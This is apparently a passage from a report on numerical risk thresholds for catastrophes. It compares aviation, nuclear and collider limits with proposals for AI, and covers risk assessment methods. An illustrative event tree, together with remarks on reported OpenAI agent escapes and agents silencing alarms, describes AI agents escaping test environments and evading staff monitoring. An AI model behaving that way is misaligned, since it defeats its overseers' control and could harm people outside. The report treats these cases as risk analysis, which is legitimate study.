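3. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft to check it against this total proved impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft had no more than 100 system failures that could be catastrophic, and divided the allowance equally among them.

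One in 10 million divided by 100 is one in a billion, so each catastrophic failure may happen at most once in a billion flight hours.

None of the inputs was precise. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* starts from about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s, which would mean four per 10 million hours caused by aircraft systems. According to the paper, regulators set the target at one per 10 million because they wanted flying to become safer. The figure of 100 failures was an assumption. If an aircraft had 1,000 such failures and each just met the limit, its systems alone would cause one accident per million hours, equal to the original estimate for all causes combined. Regulators have also chosen different totals. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (MAA), in *RA1230 Issue 6*, accepted the loss of a military aircraft to technical faults once in a million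 flying hours, ten times the civil allowance.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can test directly for a failure rate this low. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts. If three independent systems each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that all three fail in that hour is one in a billion. The calculation is invalid if a single fault can disable all three. The FAA therefore does not accept a design in which one failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. It also says that meeting the threshold is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur, and that the threshold is not a goal for the accident rate.

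### The American nuclear safety goals

American officials regulated nuclear reactors without a numerical risk threshold for three decades. In the 1950s they had too little experience to estimate the probability of an accident, so they assumed severe ones and required strong containment and distance from cities. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a method for calculating the risk of American reactors appeared only in 1975. The Three Mile Island accident then led several official bodies to call for explicit safety goals, which the NRC adopted in 1986.

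The NRC based its limits on risks people already faced. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. An average American then had roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of dying in an accident and a 1 in 500 chance of dying of cancer. The limits therefore come to about 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year.

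The NRC chose 0.1% because it expected that people living near a plant would have no special concern about a risk that low. It added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant. Others proposed quite different figures. The Atomic Industrial Forum, which represented the industry, suggested a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for the person most at risk. Chauncey Starr, who had studied voluntary and involuntary risks in 1969, proposed an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 and a design target of 1 in 100 million, which is a hundredth of the lowest risk natural hazards pose to everyone.

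The Forum also worked backwards from how often the country could tolerate another accident like Three Mile Island. It settled on once in several decades, and proposed that each reactor should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of serious core damage. At that limit, 100 reactors would have one such accident about every 100 years and 300 reactors would have one about every 33 years, so a limit derived this way has to become stricter as the industry grows.

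The NRC left sabotage out of its goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk.

### The British limits and their unit

Britain's nuclear limits go back to a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. The inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and HSE (1992) is the revised version of those guidelines. HSE reasoned that about 1 in 1,000 a year was the highest risk of death that large groups of British workers ordinarily accepted, in jobs such as mining. It set the limit for the public at 1 in 10,000 a year, which was close to the average person's chance of dying in a road accident. It considered a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 a year broadly acceptable. The ALARP test applies to risks between that level and the limits.

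These figures are sometimes quoted in the wrong unit. Koessler and colleagues give them per plant-year, but the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over nuclear safety from HSE, defines them as an individual's annual risk of death from radiation released in accidents at the site. The difference matters at a site with several reactors. If each of four reactors gave a neighbour a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of death, all four would meet a per-plant limit, but the neighbour's total risk would be four times ONR's limit.

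ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft revision, keeps both numbers but renames the lower one from "objective" to "regulatory focus level". Inspectors should not spend time seeking improvements below this level, and ONR tells them not to treat it as a target. Neither number has legal force in itself. An old plant above the upper limit may keep running for a time if the operator can show that no further improvement is reasonably practicable in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk. According to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), the final version was due in December 2026.

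### Frequency-fatality curves

Regulators use a frequency-fatality curve, or F-N curve, to limit societal risk. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. The regulator draws a limit line on the graph, and a plant passes if its whole curve stays below the line. The British engineer F.R. Farmer proposed an early version in 1967, using the amount of radioactive iodine released instead of the number of deaths.

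In 2001 HSE said that an accident killing 50 or more people was intolerable if it was likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. Multiplying 50 by 1/5,000 gives 0.01, and analysts often extend this single point into the line F = 0.01/N, where F is the highest tolerable yearly frequency of accidents killing N or more people. An accident that kills ten times as many people must then be ten times rarer. Dutch guidelines for hazardous sites used the stricter line F = 0.001/N², under which it must be 100 times rarer.

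Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 10 people, a 1 in 100,000 chance of one that kills 100, and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of one that kills 1,000. It passes the British test and fails the Dutch one at every point:

| Deaths | Plant's yearly frequency of at least this many | British-style limit (0.01/N) | Dutch limit (0.001/N²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
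| 100 | about 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The Dutch government treated its line as a guide that local authorities could exceed if they gave reasons. British nuclear sites face a stricter standard than 0.01/N. For accidents that kill 100 people or more, ONR's upper limit is 1 in 100,000 a year and its lower limit is 1 in 10 million.

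Several arguments support demanding more than a proportionate reduction. A disaster that kills 1,000 people in one town can overwhelm its hospitals and destroy the community, unlike 1,000 separate fatal accidents across a country. A single disaster can also end an industry, which the NRC gave as a reason for preventing severe damage to reactor cores even when nobody outside the plant is hurt. Estimates for very large accidents are also less reliable, which justifies a wider margin.

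However, a death in a large accident is no worse for the victim than a death in a small one, and a regulator who spends extra to prevent large accidents may save fewer people in total. The NRC's advisory committee proposed only a mild adjustment in 1980, raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. An accident that killed 1,000 people would then count as about 4,000 separate deaths, compared with a million under the Dutch line. In the same period, two engineers at the reactor company General Atomic proposed two alternative lines. At a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, one allowed 100 cancer deaths and the other allowed 0.1.

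In 1997 the British statisticians Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander argued that limit lines of any slope can produce unreasonable decisions. For example, a plant whose only possible accident would kill 100 people, with a frequency of 1.1 in 10,000 a year, fails because it is just over the British-style line, although its expected toll is 0.011 deaths a year. A second plant that stayed 10% below the line for every accident size up to 1,000 deaths would pass with an expected toll of about 0.067 deaths a year, six times as high.

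### An event that kills 8 billion people

Some of the harms people fear from advanced AI would kill everyone. None of the established rules mentions such an event, but each can be extended to it.

An event that kills everyone gives each person a risk of death equal to its own probability. A limit of 1 in 1,000,000 on individual risk therefore allows the event a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000,000. For the two lines, N is 8 billion:

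| Rule | Highest yearly probability | Expected deaths per year at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Individual limit of 1 in 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 8,000 |
| British-style line: 0.01 / 8 billion | about 10⁻¹² | 0.01 |
| Dutch line: 0.001 / (8 billion)² | about 10⁻²³ | about 10⁻¹³ |

The most permissive answer is more than 10 million billion times the strictest, a difference of nearly 17 orders of magnitude (powers of ten). The British-style line would allow human extinction once in about 800 billion years, nearly 60 times the age of the universe. The Dutch line would require a probability so low that no one could ever demonstrate it.

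The rules give such different answers because they were designed for other problems. HSE and the NRC set individual limits for people who live near a plant. An annual risk of 1 in 1,000,000 is negligible for a few thousand neighbours, among whom it means one expected death in several centuries. Applied to the whole world, the same figure means 8,000 expected deaths a year. The two lines do account for the number of deaths, but regulators drew them for accidents with tens to thousands of victims at one site. An event with 8 billion victims is millions of times larger, so a small disagreement about the slope, which hardly matters at 100 deaths, makes an enormous difference to the limit.

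Extinction also differs from a large accident in ways that a death count leaves out. Nobody would survive to rebuild or correct the rule that failed, and no later generations would be born. Anyone who gives weight to those lost generations would want a lower acceptable probability than one based only on present deaths.

### The Trinity test

The most famous numerical limit on the risk of global catastrophe may never have been set. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere or the hydrogen in the oceans. Arthur Compton, who led that part of the American bomb project, discussed this with Robert Oppenheimer. In his 1956 memoir, Compton recalls deciding that the bombs must never be made unless the calculations showed firmly that this could not happen, but he gives no numerical limit.

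The number comes from a magazine article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing Compton. According to Buck, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly less. Some later writers have misquoted this as one in three million. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, rejected the story in 1976 and said the reaction had been impossible.

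The surviving technical report, which Teller and two colleagues completed in 1946, supports Bethe on the number. It compares the energy that burning nitrogen would release with the energy it would lose and finds that the losses are greater, but it does not calculate a probability. Teller and his colleagues called further work highly desirable because their argument was complex and lacked good experimental evidence. Compton may have mentioned three in a million to Buck to express near-certainty, but there is no good evidence that anyone used that figure to decide whether to go ahead with the test in July 1945.

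### Collider safety and Adrian Kent

Physicists faced a similar question in 1999, before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York switched on a new particle collider. Some people feared it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical form of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Two groups of physicists reviewed the danger, and both pointed out that cosmic rays have been causing comparable collisions in space for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. One group concluded that the chance of a catastrophe was below 1 in 50 million. The other relied mainly on theory, but its most cautious upper limit on that chance from the cosmic-ray evidence alone was about 1 in 100,000.

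Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected in 2004 that these bounds were far less reassuring than they sounded. With 6 billion people alive, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone means an expected 120 deaths, and a 1 in 100,000 chance means 60,000. No laboratory would get permission for an experiment expected to kill 120 people. Kent compared the bounds with British policy on radiation and concluded that, for consistency, the yearly risk should be no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵. He reached that figure without counting future generations or giving extra weight to large accidents, and thought there was a respectable case for a much lower limit.

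A bound is the highest probability that the evidence leaves open, so the physicists did not expect 120 deaths. They thought the theory ruled out a catastrophe altogether. Kent's criticism is still a good one, because some of them had presented the bounds as sufficient reassurance without asking what probability would be low enough. The collider started in 2000. A 2008 review of the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva, also found no danger and set no numerical limit.

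Space agencies have come closer to using a numerical threshold. In 2012 the European Science Foundation recommended that a mission bringing samples back from Mars should have less than a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of releasing a single unsterilised particle. The limit applies to any escape, and a disaster would be less likely still, since most scientists doubt that Martian microbes exist or would harm anyone.

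### Figures proposed for AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has compared AI with nuclear power and suggested in interviews that the acceptable chance of human extinction might be around 1 in 100 million a year. The NRC's method leads to a similar figure. In 2019 three researchers at Oxford estimated from how long humans have existed that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 87,000. A thousandth of that is 1 in 87 million. The natural risk could be well below 1 in 87,000, in which case the limit would be well below 1 in 87 million.

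Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has asked companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that they will lose control of a very advanced AI. The name comes from the Trinity story. In 2025 he put the probability above 90%, which estimates the danger but doesn't set a limit on it. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has said that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, but that statement doesn't specify what chance he would accept.

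The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI will end humanity within 30 years. Spread evenly, that is roughly 0.4% to 0.7% a year, thousands of times more than the most permissive rule in the table above allows. If Hinton is even roughly right, advanced AI fails every test, even though the rules span 17 orders of magnitude. The choice of rule matters only to someone who thinks the risk is already very small.

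### Do industry figures transfer to AI?

Representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries discussed this with AI specialists at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris. According to the OECD's account, some participants pointed out that frontier AI is new and constantly changing, that there is little data on past incidents, and that a general-purpose system can cause harm in too many ways to estimate easily. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

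The NRC's history gives both sides some support. Farmer proposed his curve in 1967, and by 1973 American regulators were suggesting a limit of 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor-year for serious accidents, well before Three Mile Island. But the NRC did not adopt its safety goals until 1986. By then engineers had years of operating data and a method for calculating reactor risk, and the NRC still told its staff not to license plants based on the numbers alone.

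The British and American limits on individual risk are the easiest to apply to AI. They are based on the dangers of ordinary life, which are the same whether a new danger comes from a reactor or a computer. A regulator could reasonably require that AI add no more than 1 in 1,000,000 to anyone's yearly chance of death, as long as the regulator also set a stricter limit for events that kill many people.

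Aviation's limit of a one in a billion chance applies to one type of failure in one hour of flight. AI has no equivalent of either, so the figure can't be reused, but a regulator could use the method behind it. The regulator would set a total acceptable risk of catastrophe for the world, such as 1 in 100 million a year, and divide it equally among five developers and three routes to catastrophe: cyber-attacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Each developer could then have at most a 1 in 1.5 billion chance a year of causing a catastrophe by each route. The regulator would have to divide the total again whenever a new developer appeared.

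This only works if the list of routes is complete. Boeing's analysis of the 737 MAX, for example, was incomplete because it did not class a malfunction of MCAS, a piece of flight-control software, as catastrophic. The software therefore did not have to meet the strictest requirements. It could act on a reading from a single faulty sensor, and it contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. AI developers have had a few years to learn how their systems fail, compared with decades for aircraft makers.

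The NRC excluded sabotage because it couldn't measure the risk, but much of the concern about AI is that people will use it to attack others. An AI threshold with the same exclusion would leave out some of the worst cases.

Even an imprecise threshold can be useful. Koessler and colleagues argue that a company that commits to a number in advance will find it harder to talk itself into accepting a risk that is inconvenient to avoid. They also warn that a limit gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. That danger is greatest where outsiders can't check the estimate, and nobody can yet check a claim that an AI model has a 1 in 100 million chance of causing extinction. For now, numerical thresholds are therefore more useful for deciding how cautious to be than for approving a particular model.

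### Should expected benefits loosen the limit?

Koessler and colleagues define risk as harm alone, so benefits count only when someone decides how much risk to accept. Google included benefits in that decision in 2018, when it promised to go ahead with risky AI applications only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

A larger benefit can justify a larger risk, which is why doctors give cancer patients drugs that would be too dangerous for a headache. If advanced AI could cure major diseases, refusing to build it would also lead to deaths. Suppose having it a year earlier would save 1 million people. If we count only people alive today, that benefit would justify a chance of up to 1 million in 8 billion, or 1 in 8,000, of killing everyone. This is 125 times the individual limit of 1 in 1,000,000 and about 100 million times what the British-style line allows.

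The economist Charles Jones showed in 2024 that the acceptable level of risk depends heavily on what people value. In one of his examples, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to people's satisfaction, they should run the technology for about 40 years and accept a one in three chance of extinction over that period. If each doubling adds less as they get richer, they should accept far less risk. But if AI also greatly reduced deaths from disease, even these more cautious people would accept a high risk.

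There are three good reasons not to let benefits raise the limit this far. Keating's objection to trading one person's harm for another's benefit applies here, since a developer would impose the risk on billions of people who had not agreed to it, many of whom might gain little. The calculation also leaves out future generations. Finally, the choice is often between building AI now and building it later with better safeguards, in which case only the benefits lost through delay should count. In the example, a year's delay would mean 1 million more deaths, but it would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. Anyone who shares Hinton's estimate would probably expect a year of safety work to achieve that.

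The case for weighing benefits against harms is stronger when the harms are smaller. A model that slightly increases fraud but helps millions of people with their work may be worth releasing, and the fraud victims can be compensated. A regulator could follow the British approach by setting an upper limit on the risk of catastrophe that normally applies however large the promised benefits, and weighing benefits against costs below that limit.

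## Estimating the probability of events that have never happened

A limit of 1 in 1,000,000 a year is useful only if somebody can work out whether a technology meets it. Regulators have no past cases to count for a catastrophe that has never happened, as they do for road deaths. Engineers instead estimate its probability from the smaller events that would have to come first, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. According to the NRC, the method starts from three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be.

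### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with one thing going wrong and follows it forward, branching wherever a safeguard either works or fails. Suppose an AI developer tests agents that can hack, and wants to know how likely one is to escape and cause a disaster outside the company. The figures are invented:

| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to leave the test environment | 1 in 100 |
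| The barriers around the environment fail | 1 in 10 |
| Staff fail to notice in time | 1 in 10 |
| The agent causes a disaster elsewhere | 1 in 1,000 |

Multiplying the four figures gives a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster for each test, so a developer that runs 10,000 tests a year has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one each year.

A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. Suppose the barriers fail if staff set up the network wrongly or if the agent finds a flaw in each of two security programs. The chance of a wrong setup is 6%, and the chance that the agent finds a flaw is 20% for each program. The chance that it finds flaws in both is 20% × 20%, or 4%. The chance of at least one cause is then 6% + 4% − (6% × 4%), or 9.76%, which is roughly the 1 in 10 in the table. The subtraction avoids double-counting cases where both causes occur.

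As in the aviation calculation, the 4% is correct only if the two flaws are independent. If both programs share the same code, one flaw could defeat both, and the barriers would then fail about 25% of the time. A single fire similarly disabled all of one reactor's emergency core cooling systems at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in March 1975. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks had set fire to the foam around some cables. Operators had to cool the reactor with other pumps.

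The third step in the table has the same weakness. If any agent that can break through the barriers can also silence the alarms, as some of OpenAI's agents reportedly could, staff will never notice in time, and the yearly chance of a disaster rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

The last stage is to report the uncertainty. Analysts give each step a range instead of a single figure. A computer then picks a value from each range, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. If each of the four figures could be 10 times too high or too low and the errors are unrelated, some of them cancel out, and the result could be wrong by a factor of about 100 either way. The yearly chance of a disaster would then be between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10.

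Breaking an accident into steps helps because the early steps may happen often enough to count. For example, OpenAI has acknowledged more than 80 escapes, so an analyst who also knew how many tests it had run could check the first two rows of the table against that record. No such record exists for the last row.

### What a thousand clean tests show

Testers can estimate the probability of some steps, but the number of trials limits how low a failure rate they can establish. Suppose a model refuses all of 1,000 dangerous requests. If its true rate of answering such requests were 0.3%, it would still have about a 5% chance of passing the whole test, since 0.997^1000 is about 0.05. The testers can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 0.3%. In general, after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

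A failure rate of 0.3% could be far too high. If people sent the model a million dangerous requests a day, it would answer 3,000 of them. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure. To meet aviation's standard of one in a billion, they would need about 3 billion.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Testers may learn little more from a thousand rewordings of one question than from the original, and attackers will look for questions the testers did not ask.

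By the same rule, the world's record of about 80 years without a nuclear war is by itself compatible with a yearly chance of almost 4%.

### Asking experts

Where there are no data, analysts ask experts. Expert elicitation is a structured way of doing this, meant to reduce the usual biases. In a Delphi study, experts make their estimates separately, discuss each other's reasoning and then estimate again.

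Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) ran such a study for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, and reported it in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They asked cybersecurity experts how much AI would help criminals who attack small and medium-sized businesses with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. For each quantity, each expert gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range.

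Nine of the 43 experts SaferAI approached agreed to take part in its study. That one scenario required about 50 estimates from each of them, and studies of this kind take weeks or months. An expert who disagrees with everyone else should normally give a wider range, but only some of the nine did so. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group average and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert, apparently overlooking the baseline figure, estimated that a quantity would be only a third as large with AI as without it.

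Few people understand both AI and the field it might disrupt. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, by Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), draws on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed two substitutes for such experts. One is people with a good general forecasting record, though they may lack the technical knowledge. The other is language models playing the part of experts, which is cheap but relies on the same kind of system whose risk is being estimated.

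### The Reactor Safety Study

The first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed for the US government. His team used event trees and fault trees to estimate that a reactor's core had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting each year. The study's summary compared the danger to the public from 100 reactors with the danger from meteorites.

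Critics attacked the study so strongly that in 1977 the NRC appointed a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis. The committee praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and criticised the summary for ignoring the uncertainty in the estimates. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* also lists incomplete data and unsound comparisons with other risks as faults. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* described the withdrawal at the time as a psychological boost for opponents of nuclear power.

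Two months later, a valve at Three Mile Island stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important causes of accidents, and the study's reputation recovered.

The accident did less to support the estimate of 1 in 20,000, for which Rasmussen's team had weaker evidence than it had for what could go wrong. American commercial reactors had by then run for a combined 400 to 500 years or so, and at the estimated rate the chance of a core melting by 1979 was only about 2%. One accident can't show whether the estimate was too low or the industry was unlucky.

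### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a flight at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that, if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

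The shuttles flew 135 times, and NASA lost two of them. The chance of at least two losses was about 39% if the engineers' figure was right, and about one in a million if the managers' figure was. Even the engineers may have been too optimistic about the early flights, since NASA analysts near the end of the programme estimated the risk on each of those flights at about 1 in 10.

Before the accident, the managers could have compared their figure with the record of other rockets. Feynman cited nearly 2,900 launches, of which about 1 in 25 had failed. The shuttle was a new design and received more care than most rockets, so they had reason to expect a lower failure rate, but hardly one 4,000 times lower. NASA's managers also had a launch schedule to keep, much as an AI developer estimating the danger of its own model has a product to release.

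### When the calculation itself is wrong

The ranges in a risk assessment cover uncertainty about each step, but they don't cover the chance that the whole argument is mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters when the calculated probability is very low. The true probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

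Suppose a report calculates a 1 in a billion chance of disaster, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, in which case the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes almost exactly 1 in a billion to the overall probability of disaster. The possibility that it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million. The total is therefore about 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

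A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 and 10 of every 1,000 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts make such mistakes even when lives depend on the answer. In 1954 American scientists expected Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died.

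One group calculated that the Brookhaven particle collider had a less than 2 in a billion chance of creating a dangerous strangelet in each year of operation. The calculation took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than the physicists had assumed. If such disasters were common in the universe, anyone still alive to consider the question would be on a planet that had escaped them. This flaw turned out to be harmless, because when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for it, they put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion a year.

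That outcome depends on the least certain number in the formula, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. In the example, if that chance were 1 in 1,000,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the total would be only 2 in a billion. Ord and colleagues accept that people have very little idea what value to use. Their result is a good reason to distrust a claim of one in a billion, but it doesn't establish that the real figure is one in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist named Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ that CERN's collider would cause a black-hole disaster. There is even more reason to distrust that claim, because no human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small, whatever the true risk.

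Ord and colleagues reject the objection that this reasoning would forbid everything because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, which makes dropping it no more dangerous than holding on to it. The objection that a flaw could just as easily mean the report had overestimated the risk holds for a calculated risk of 50%, but not for one in a billion, because the true risk could then be much higher but only very slightly lower.

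The best safeguard against a flawed argument is to have several independent ones. The 2008 analysis of black holes at CERN's collider used three. First, physics suggests that any black holes would evaporate at once. Second, if they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar ones that the Earth would have stopped and survived. Third, if they lost their charge, any that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws were unrelated, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a billion.

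Suppose a regulator adopted Stuart Russell's suggested limit on extinction risk from AI, 1 in 100 million a year, and the annual risk was 1 in 1,000 if the developer's safety argument was flawed. The developer would then need an argument with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being flawed, even though researchers only partly understand these systems.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the nuclear method can't be reused unchanged for AI. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and circuit breakers, look up how often each one fails and combine the rates, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also fail in a way that nobody anticipated.

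One alternative starts with the features of the AI system: its capabilities, what it knows, which tools and systems it can reach, and which parts of society it could affect. Assessors trace how each feature could lead to harm, and also work backwards from possible harms to the features that could cause them. They place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000", and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the results into a report card. Broad bands reflect the uncertainty better than exact figures, but two assessors could still choose different bands, and there are no past AI catastrophes to check their choices against.

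SaferAI's models of AI misuse go further and estimate damage in dollars. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In each model, the expected yearly damage is the product of four numbers: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. For example, 100 attackers who each make 10 attempts a year, with a 5% chance of success and $1 million of damage per success, would do $50 million of damage a year. If AI increased each of the four numbers by half, the damage would rise about fivefold, to $253 million, and overestimating each number by half would inflate the estimate by the same factor.

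Murray and colleagues used two sets of hacking exercises to connect these numbers to real AI models. They asked how each number would change if criminals had an AI that could solve a given exercise. The human experts answered this only for ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. For all nine scenarios, the team had a language model answer in the roles of five invented experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

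In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. The estimate rose most for phishing by amateurs. It fell in the other two scenarios, which were attacks by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might hinder the attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the original ones, which lowered the average for reasons unrelated to crime.

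In the one scenario that people also assessed, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans also expected a far larger increase in total damage, in some cases more than ten times as large. If the humans were right, the models understate the danger. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. The finding that AI helped with most kinds of attack is more believable than any of the dollar figures.

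The specialists at Jackson and colleagues' workshop identified problems that affect all such models. Most models treat their inputs as unrelated, although an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Accounting for these links soon becomes impractical as inputs are added, because 5 inputs form 10 pairs and 10 inputs form 45. Adding detail when the data are poor can therefore create a "false sense of accuracy".

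Risk models also cover only the scenarios somebody thought of. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the possible misuses of their systems. The models' totals are therefore best read as lower bounds on the risk, which can show that an AI system is too dangerous to release but not that it is safe enough.

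Researchers can test parts of a catastrophe forecast even when there are no past catastrophes to check the whole forecast against. For instance, trials can measure how much an AI model helps novices with one step of an attack. Jackson and colleagues also suggest building several risk models on different assumptions. If one estimates yearly damage at $100 million and another at $2 billion, but the same safeguard reduces the damage most in both, a developer can choose that safeguard without knowing which estimate is right.

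### False precision and unavoidable choices

Many people think that putting numbers on AI catastrophe does more harm than good. An essay in the Breakthrough Journal is sceptical of "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability that AI will end in disaster. It recommends examining the routes to catastrophe and the assumptions behind "seemingly precise" claims. This criticism is fair for a bare figure such as 10%, which gives readers nothing to check, but it applies less to a fault tree, which sets out the route and the assumptions so that critics can dispute each one.

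A stronger objection is that people remember the number and forget the warnings attached to it. The Reactor Safety Study gave ranges for its estimates, but its summary reassured readers by comparing the risk from reactor accidents to the risk from meteorites. A developer could likewise publish an estimate of one in a million with pages of caveats, and its executives could quote only the estimate.

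The main reply to doubts about these estimates is that someone has to make the choice anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the AI debate with the *Challenger* disaster, argues that imprecise and contested probabilities are normal in risk management, and that there is no alternative to using them when doing nothing is one of the options. Suppose a developer expects a new model to bring $10 billion of benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If the developer weighs costs against benefits and releases the model, it is acting as though the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000. Writing that number down lets other people ask what evidence supports it, though it doesn't make the number more accurate.

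This reply works only against people who weigh expected costs and benefits. Someone who follows maximin, which compares only worst outcomes, needs to know whether a catastrophe is realistic but not how likely it is. And although a release decision implies a probability, that is no reason to trust a particular estimate of it.

How much the imprecision matters depends on where the limit is. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1 million a year. If credible estimates for a model run from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the model fails whichever estimate is right. If they run from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 million, the estimates can't settle whether it passes. The decision then depends on who has the burden of proof, which *Edwards* put on the company and *Benzene* on the regulator.

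## Turning a risk threshold into tests of an AI model

Nobody can test an AI model directly for a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. Testers can only find out what it does, such as whether it answers a specialist's questions or breaks into a practice network. Someone therefore has to work out which test results would mean that the risk is too high. Koessler and colleagues propose doing this in four steps:

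1. Set a risk threshold, stated as a probability and severity of harm.
2. Model the ways in which an AI system could lead to that harm.
3. Work out how capable a model would have to be for the risk to cross the threshold.
4. Test the model for that capability.

The third step produces a capability threshold, which the developer can use from day to day without estimating the risk again for every decision.

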